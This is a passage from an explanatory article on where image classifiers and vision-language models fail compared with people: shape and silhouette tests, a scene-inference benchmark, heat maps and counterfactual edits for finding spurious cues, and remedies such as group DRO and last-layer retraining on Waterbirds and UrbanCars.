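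Bowers and colleagues criticise networks as theories of human vision but accept that they classify photographs extraordinarily well. A network can find tumours without working like a radiologist's brain. Differences from human vision matter to users mainly when they predict a network's errors, for instance on pictures that lack the details it relies on.

### Silhouettes and small crosses

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested this with object outlines in a September 2026 study in *iScience*. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small objects, which kept inner details but removed the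 usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. Whenever the silhouette was the only clue, the networks did worse than people. Networks trained on pictures with text were generally more human-like, but not when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily, while most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode".

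This second result is less damning than it sounds. All four answers are ImageNet classes, so many of the networks probably had to pick one label from ImageNet's list for a picture that contained both a cat and a pattern of crosses. Firestone points out that one person may call Michelangelo's David "man" and another "marble" even though both see the same statue. A fairer test would have the networks label the outlined shape, or check whether "cat" was among their top few labels.

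*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compared people with five networks on objects whose shape and texture conflicted. The people were told to classify by shape and ignore texture, and they were right 87% of the time. The networks, which had no such instruction, favoured the correct shape in 35% of cases and the texture in 27%. To limit the effect of the missing instruction, the paper also counted texture answers as correct, but the networks still reached only about 61%, so the instruction can't explain the whole gap.

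The plain silhouettes in the New York study are the stronger evidence, since they contain nothing else to name. They test perception almost directly, because naming a silhouette requires little inference beyond recognising the shape. However, the comparison is still unequal, because people know silhouettes from shadows, road signs and picture books, while photographs used for training contain few of them. The result therefore shows a weakness in these networks as trained, but does not establish a limit on what networks of the same design could learn.

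Kato, He and colleagues expect the weakness to matter for self-driving cars in fog or at dusk, when people fall back on rough outlines. That is plausible, but a black shape on a plain background is much simpler than a pedestrian in fog.

### From seeing to inferring

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare people with vision-language models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) describes the older one, *BabyVision*, as a set of basic visual tasks that young children solve easily and models often fail. The answer is always in the picture, so BabyVision mainly tests perception. Comparing models with children also rules out specialist knowledge as the reason people do better.

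Comparing a model with children can be unfair. To find which of three tangled strings leads to a kite, a child can follow each string with a finger. A model that must answer in words, without drawing on the picture or enlarging it, may fail even if it could trace the string with those tools.

Guo and colleagues designed a benchmark, Humanity's Sixth Sense, to test what people infer from a scene. Its 522 tasks use 288 pictures and 234 videos. In one task, participants judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and in another, they explain why someone stops chasing a bus. Participants answer in their own words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compares each answer with a reference written by a person. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every required point.

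| | People | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra without the picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 93.1% | 53.6% | 6.6% |
| Pictures | 94.1% | 55.6% | 2.4% |
| Videos | 91.9% | 51.1% | 11.7% |
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Space and physical objects | 94.9% | 53.6% | 5.5% |
| Social situations | 89.1% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% | 6.5% |

A later model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scores 55.4% on the Scale Labs leaderboard. It is not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra, because the score has a margin of error of about four points either way. Still, progress has been quick, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 30.0%.

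The last column shows that the question text alone reveals little about the answers. The figure may be somewhat low because the prompt for the blind test told the model not to guess if it lacked information. Even counting every task where at least one of three blind attempts succeeded, GPT-6 Astra solved 67 tasks, or 13%, which is 40 points below its score with the pictures and videos.

The human score is also biased, because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if reviewers agreed unanimously on the answer, which left 522 of 3,466 tasks. Suppose half of all draft questions are clear and people answer 97% of them correctly, while the other half are vague and people answer 70% correctly. If three reviewers must all give the intended answer, 91% of the clear questions remain but only 34% of the vague ones. This filter alone raises human accuracy from 83.5% to about 90%. Buckner (2019) warns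 in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that people generally tend to measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Here the effect is probably small compared with a gap of 40 points, and removing vague questions may have raised the models' scores too.

The conditions were not quite equal for videos. GPT-6 Astra received at most 500 still frames per video, no more than two per second, and some other models received 50 or fewer. When Guo and colleagues reduced the number from 500 to 10, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 17.9 points, so missing frames can lower accuracy substantially. But they can't explain the equally wide gap on still pictures.

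Tools made more difference for some models. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Claude Code, a program that let it inspect the material repeatedly, for example by cropping and enlarging it. In Firestone's terms, the single-answer test had considerably understated the model's competence. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with a similar program called Codex, still reached only 59.3%.

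Closer inspection helped models find details they had overlooked, but it did not help them judge depth. Across four combinations of model and program, models mistook an overlap in the flat picture for alignment in space 102 times without closer inspection and 101 times with it. People had answered the same questions from the same flat pictures, so the pictures probably contained the necessary clues.

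Guo and colleagues tried to exclude purely perceptual questions by rejecting any task that a sharp close-up would settle. Yet when they sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, they attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible (such as the direction a person was facing), 41% to missing what the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. The 41% includes cases of overlooking the decisive clue, which made up 21% of all errors and could often count as failures of perception too.

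These shares are rough because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. But individual cases support the same conclusion. When asked whether a plough's chains were pulling its weight, GPT-6 Astra answered that they hung slack and therefore bore no load. The inference was sound, but the chains were taut according to the reference answer.

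## Finding deceptive cues and removing them

A wrong answer does not show which part of the picture led to it. Researchers can find out what a system relies on by mapping the influence of each region, editing the pictures or sorting the mistakes by subgroup, but each of these methods can miss a cue.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture by its influence on the model's answer. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the score for "cow", and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps of this general kind to find that the older horse classifier relied on the source tag. Li and colleagues found that the maps for ResNet-50 highlight the watermark in ImageNet's carton pictures.

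Both cues were visible and confined to one spot. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) object in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that people mostly inspect heat maps one picture at a time and assume they will recognise a cue when they see it. Networks can predict a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot, so the map of such a cue might look unremarkable. A map also shows which region matters but not which property of that region. If the cow's body is highlighted, the network may be using the body's shape or just its brown colour.

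### Editing one feature at a time

A heat map can suggest that a model relies on a particular cue, and editing the image tests this. The tester changes only the suspected cue and compares the model's answers before and after. A changed answer shows that the cue matters, but the cue may still matter if the answer stays the same, because other cues can outweigh it.

Suppose a network adds up points for "cow": 2 for the animal's shape, 3 for grass and 3 for a fence. Sand and a missing fence each count as −3, and the network answers "cow" if the total is above zero. A cow on fenced grass gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Replacing the grass with sand lowers the total to 2, as does removing only the fence, so neither edit alone changes the answer. Making both edits lowers the total to −4, and the network no longer answers "cow".

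*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) added eight artificial cues to pictures of cats and dogs and compared two tests for finding them in trained networks. A test that counted changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight.

Image generators now make many of these edits, but they make mistakes. In Alavi's experiments, the generated edits hardly ever damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. A tester who trusted these edits would underestimate how much the background matters.

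Almost any large edit changes the score a little, so the tester needs a harmless edit for comparison, such as swapping one lake for another. When Alavi used simple pixel changes as the comparison, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless swaps. With like-for-like swaps as the comparison, it flagged none.

### Scoring each subgroup

The background rule for cows and camels has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Researchers can discover this without access to the network's inner workings, but they have to suspect that the network relies on the background and label the background in every test picture.

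The number of subgroups doubles with each yes-or-no cue, so two animals and five cues make 64. Many of these will contain very few pictures. If a network's true accuracy on a subgroup is 80%, its measured accuracy on 25 pictures has a standard error of eight percentage points. With 20 such subgroups, the lowest score would typically be about 65% by chance alone. A poor result on one small subgroup is therefore a reason to collect more pictures of that kind before blaming a cue.

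### Automatic discovery of shortcut groups

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automated part of the search. Suppose an auditor suspects that a network for chest X-rays relies on signs of the patient's sex. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reference network for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and another network to predict sex.
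2. Make heat maps of all three networks for every test picture, divide each map into a grid and rank the squares by influence.
3. Subtract whatever the reference network's ranking explains from the other two rankings, and measure how closely the remainders agree. Close agreement suggests a shortcut.
4. Sort the pictures into groups in which similar squares account for the result.

This method builds on one from 2025 that combined the rankings across the whole dataset, which can hide a cue that appears in only some pictures. The groups also differ in their error rates, so an auditor can start with the group that has the highest. But this method needs an attribute that someone already suspects and has labelled, and enough balanced data for the reference network. An organisation with that much balanced data could consider using the reference network itself.

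Alavi's procedure looks for deceptive cues without needing a prior guess about what they are. A program writes captions for the pictures that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and for those it gets right most confidently. It then looks for differences between the two sets and tests each difference with an edit. The procedure correctly identified the background as the cue in a standard bird benchmark.

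No method for finding and removing deceptive cues can work from the training pictures and their labels alone, because a cue that always matches the label predicts it as well as the object does. Someone has to supply the missing information, for instance by approving an edit that changes the meadow in a picture but keeps the label.

### Three remedies, tried on birds

The bird benchmark is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. The 4,795 training pictures comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient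 for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four sizes with the two kinds of bird swapped.)

**Balanced data.** The simplest remedy is to show the network all four groups equally often, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. Each picture of a waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land. The developer can instead discard pictures until every group has 56. That leaves 224 pictures, less than 5% of the data, yet Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method.

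**Group distributionally robust optimisation**, or group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Plain training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all pictures. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss:

minimise over θ the value of max(L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses in the m groups. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on the common 95% of pictures and 2.0 on the rare 5%, while another has 0.3 and 0.4. Plain training prefers the first, with an average of 0.195 against 0.305. Group DRO prefers the second, because 0.4 is less than 2.0.

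The algorithm assigns each group an importance, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each adjustment of the network by the importance of the picture's group. If two groups start at 50% each and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, multiplying each importance by e^(loss/2) and rescaling so that they total 100% gives 28% and 72%.

This can fail when a large network memorises its training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero and no worst group is left to improve. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces, it was no better than plain training, at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large weights heavily, which raised the Waterbirds figure to about 85%. When they also made the algorithm favour small groups, whose good training results carry over less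 well to new pictures, the figure rose to 90.5%.

**Retraining the last layer** leaves most of the network alone:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns features into a score for each label.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, keeping the features fixed.

This can work because the features may already describe the bird well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test pictures and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

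The table gives the main results on Waterbirds. The averages assume the same mix of groups as in training.

| Method | Average | Worst group | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Balanced sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Plain training | 98.1% | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
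| Last layer retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The two results for plain training differ by 11 points, so small differences between methods tested in different studies mean little. Alavi ran the methods under the same conditions and measured worst-group accuracies of 74.1% for plain training, 86.3% for group DRO and 92.2% for last-layer retraining.

The remedies can make a network less accurate on familiar pictures. Retraining the last layer raised the error rate from 1.9% to 5.8% on pictures with the same backgrounds as in training. If the worst-group figures held for all birds on the wrong background, retraining would reduce total errors only when such birds made up more than about a fifth of the pictures. Below that share, the plain network would make fewer mistakes, though they would be concentrated among those birds.

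Last-layer retraining also fails if the network has not learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whereas Alavi trained one from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four strong cues. Retraining the last layer of Alavi's network gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, compared with about 71% for retraining the whole network on edited pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to deceptive cues.

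### How much of the gain carries over

In Waterbirds, the deceptive cue is already labelled, and every group in the test also occurs in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied a harder problem, in which a network trains on several kinds of pictures and is then tested on a new kind. It compared plain training with eight special methods on seven datasets, including the wildlife cameras at new sites. Each method got the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and the comparison required training 45,900 networks.

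Plain training averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best special method and 65.5% for group DRO. It also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. They credit a larger network, varied alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning, and note that these might also improve competing methods. The progress reported in earlier papers may therefore reflect weak baselines.

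This doesn't contradict the Waterbirds results. A method that gives more weight to a rare group can help when the training data includes that group, but when the change is new, the data has no examples of it to weight.

Even among benchmarks built around deceptive cues, the same method can rank very differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that, in published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++, another collection of objects in varied surroundings. By the paper's measure, the deceptive cue accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but not of NICO++, so a method that suits one may not suit the other.

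One suggested rule is to choose the method that did best on the benchmark most like one's own data. This rule gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but never by much more than two points. Simple balancing was one of the methods that did consistently well, so it is a sensible first choice.

Newer models' results on pasted pictures are also hard to interpret. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that vision-language models not trained on Waterbirds still did worse when the background was misleading, but warns that some errors may come from the pictures' artificial look.

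### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Most pictures contain more than one cue. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called UrbanCars, in which each picture shows a car on a city or country background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the background and the second object each match the car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost, compared with pictures mixed as in training:

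| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last layer retrained, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last layer retrained, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With background labels only, group DRO relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the second object. Using labels for both cues reduced both losses, but overall accuracy fell from about 98% to 92%.

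The imaginary cow detector shows how this can happen. A cow on unfenced grass gets 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 points, so grass makes up for the missing fence. If a developer removes the network's reliance on grass, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer becomes wrong. The same change raises the score of a cow on unfenced sand from −4 to −1, which is still wrong. Alavi proved for a simplified model that removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of particular groups. The table is consistent with this, since the losses in the last column shrank even with labels for only one cue.

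Alavi confirmed the pattern on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds whose only misleading cue was the watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Removing every cue isn't always necessary. If the cow's shape were worth 4 points, removing the grass alone would be enough, because 4 − 3 is still above zero.

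Removing only some of the cues can fail if a few of the edits are wrong. When the edits covered only the background cue and 5% of them had accidentally replaced the bird with one of the other kind, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A person should therefore check a sample of the edits before training.

Li and colleagues proposed training a separate last layer for each kind of edit and another classifier to weight each layer's output. Without using labels for the cues, this reduced the three losses on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method still requires knowing which cues to edit.

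### Training a network to have better heat maps

When a heat map shows that a network relies on the background, explanation-guided training tries to correct the map directly. It adds a penalty when influence falls outside the region that people have marked as the object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. They added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background or a colour cast over the whole picture.

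Penalising the maps increased the share of influence on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the cue no longer predicted the label, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Using the same outlines to train on the object without its surroundings raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This method worked best against squares and backgrounds, and less well against the colour cast, which also covers the object.

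These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test pictures with random cues. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) had earlier reported a similar result on Waterbirds. The method whose heat maps best matched the birds had the lowest accuracy on "Flip", a test set designed to break the usual link between bird and background. A heat map that covers the bird is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using the background.

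### Designing a test that is harder to fool

Better tests could have revealed many of the failures described in earlier sections before anyone relied on the scores. They differ greatly in cost.

The easiest way to find deceptive cues is a blind baseline, which means running the benchmark once more without the images. This would have exposed the chest X-ray questions on which a small text-only model beat radiologists. Repairing such a benchmark is harder, because few questions may remain after removing those that a model can answer without the images. For a system that receives no text, a tester can instead erase the object from the image and check whether the answer stays the same.

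Fixing the threshold before the test would have revealed how much a leading defect detector's accuracy depended on the test labels. This requires holding back a few hundred good parts from training and publishing a less impressive number. Training settings should also be fixed in advance. On a benchmark of coloured digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised one method's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% just by choosing its settings on pictures like those used for testing.

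Records of lighting and equipment would have helped the pneumonia researchers, who noticed one department's reversed X-rays only by eye. With the department and machine on file, they could have compared pneumonia rates between machines before training. Most cameras and scanners already record their settings, so the main work is preserving and checking the records. But records cannot make up for conditions missing from the data. If all five days of the police camera test are recorded as sunny, a force can see that nobody has tested the system in the rain, but not how it would perform there.

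Testing the pneumonia network on X-rays from a new site showed that its AUROC was inflated, but such a test requires a lot of labelling. To measure a true positive rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 250 X-rays with pneumonia. If only 1.2% of its X-rays show the disease, as at NIH, it would have to label about 21,000 randomly chosen ones to find that many.

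A field test is the only one of these that would have caught the problem with bright rooms in the Thai clinics. It can also require by far the most resources. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women and took years. A less demanding option is to run the system alongside normal work without showing anyone its answers, as researchers did with Google's mammography system in Britain. This can reveal a change in the images, but it can't show how nurses respond when the system repeatedly rejects a photograph.
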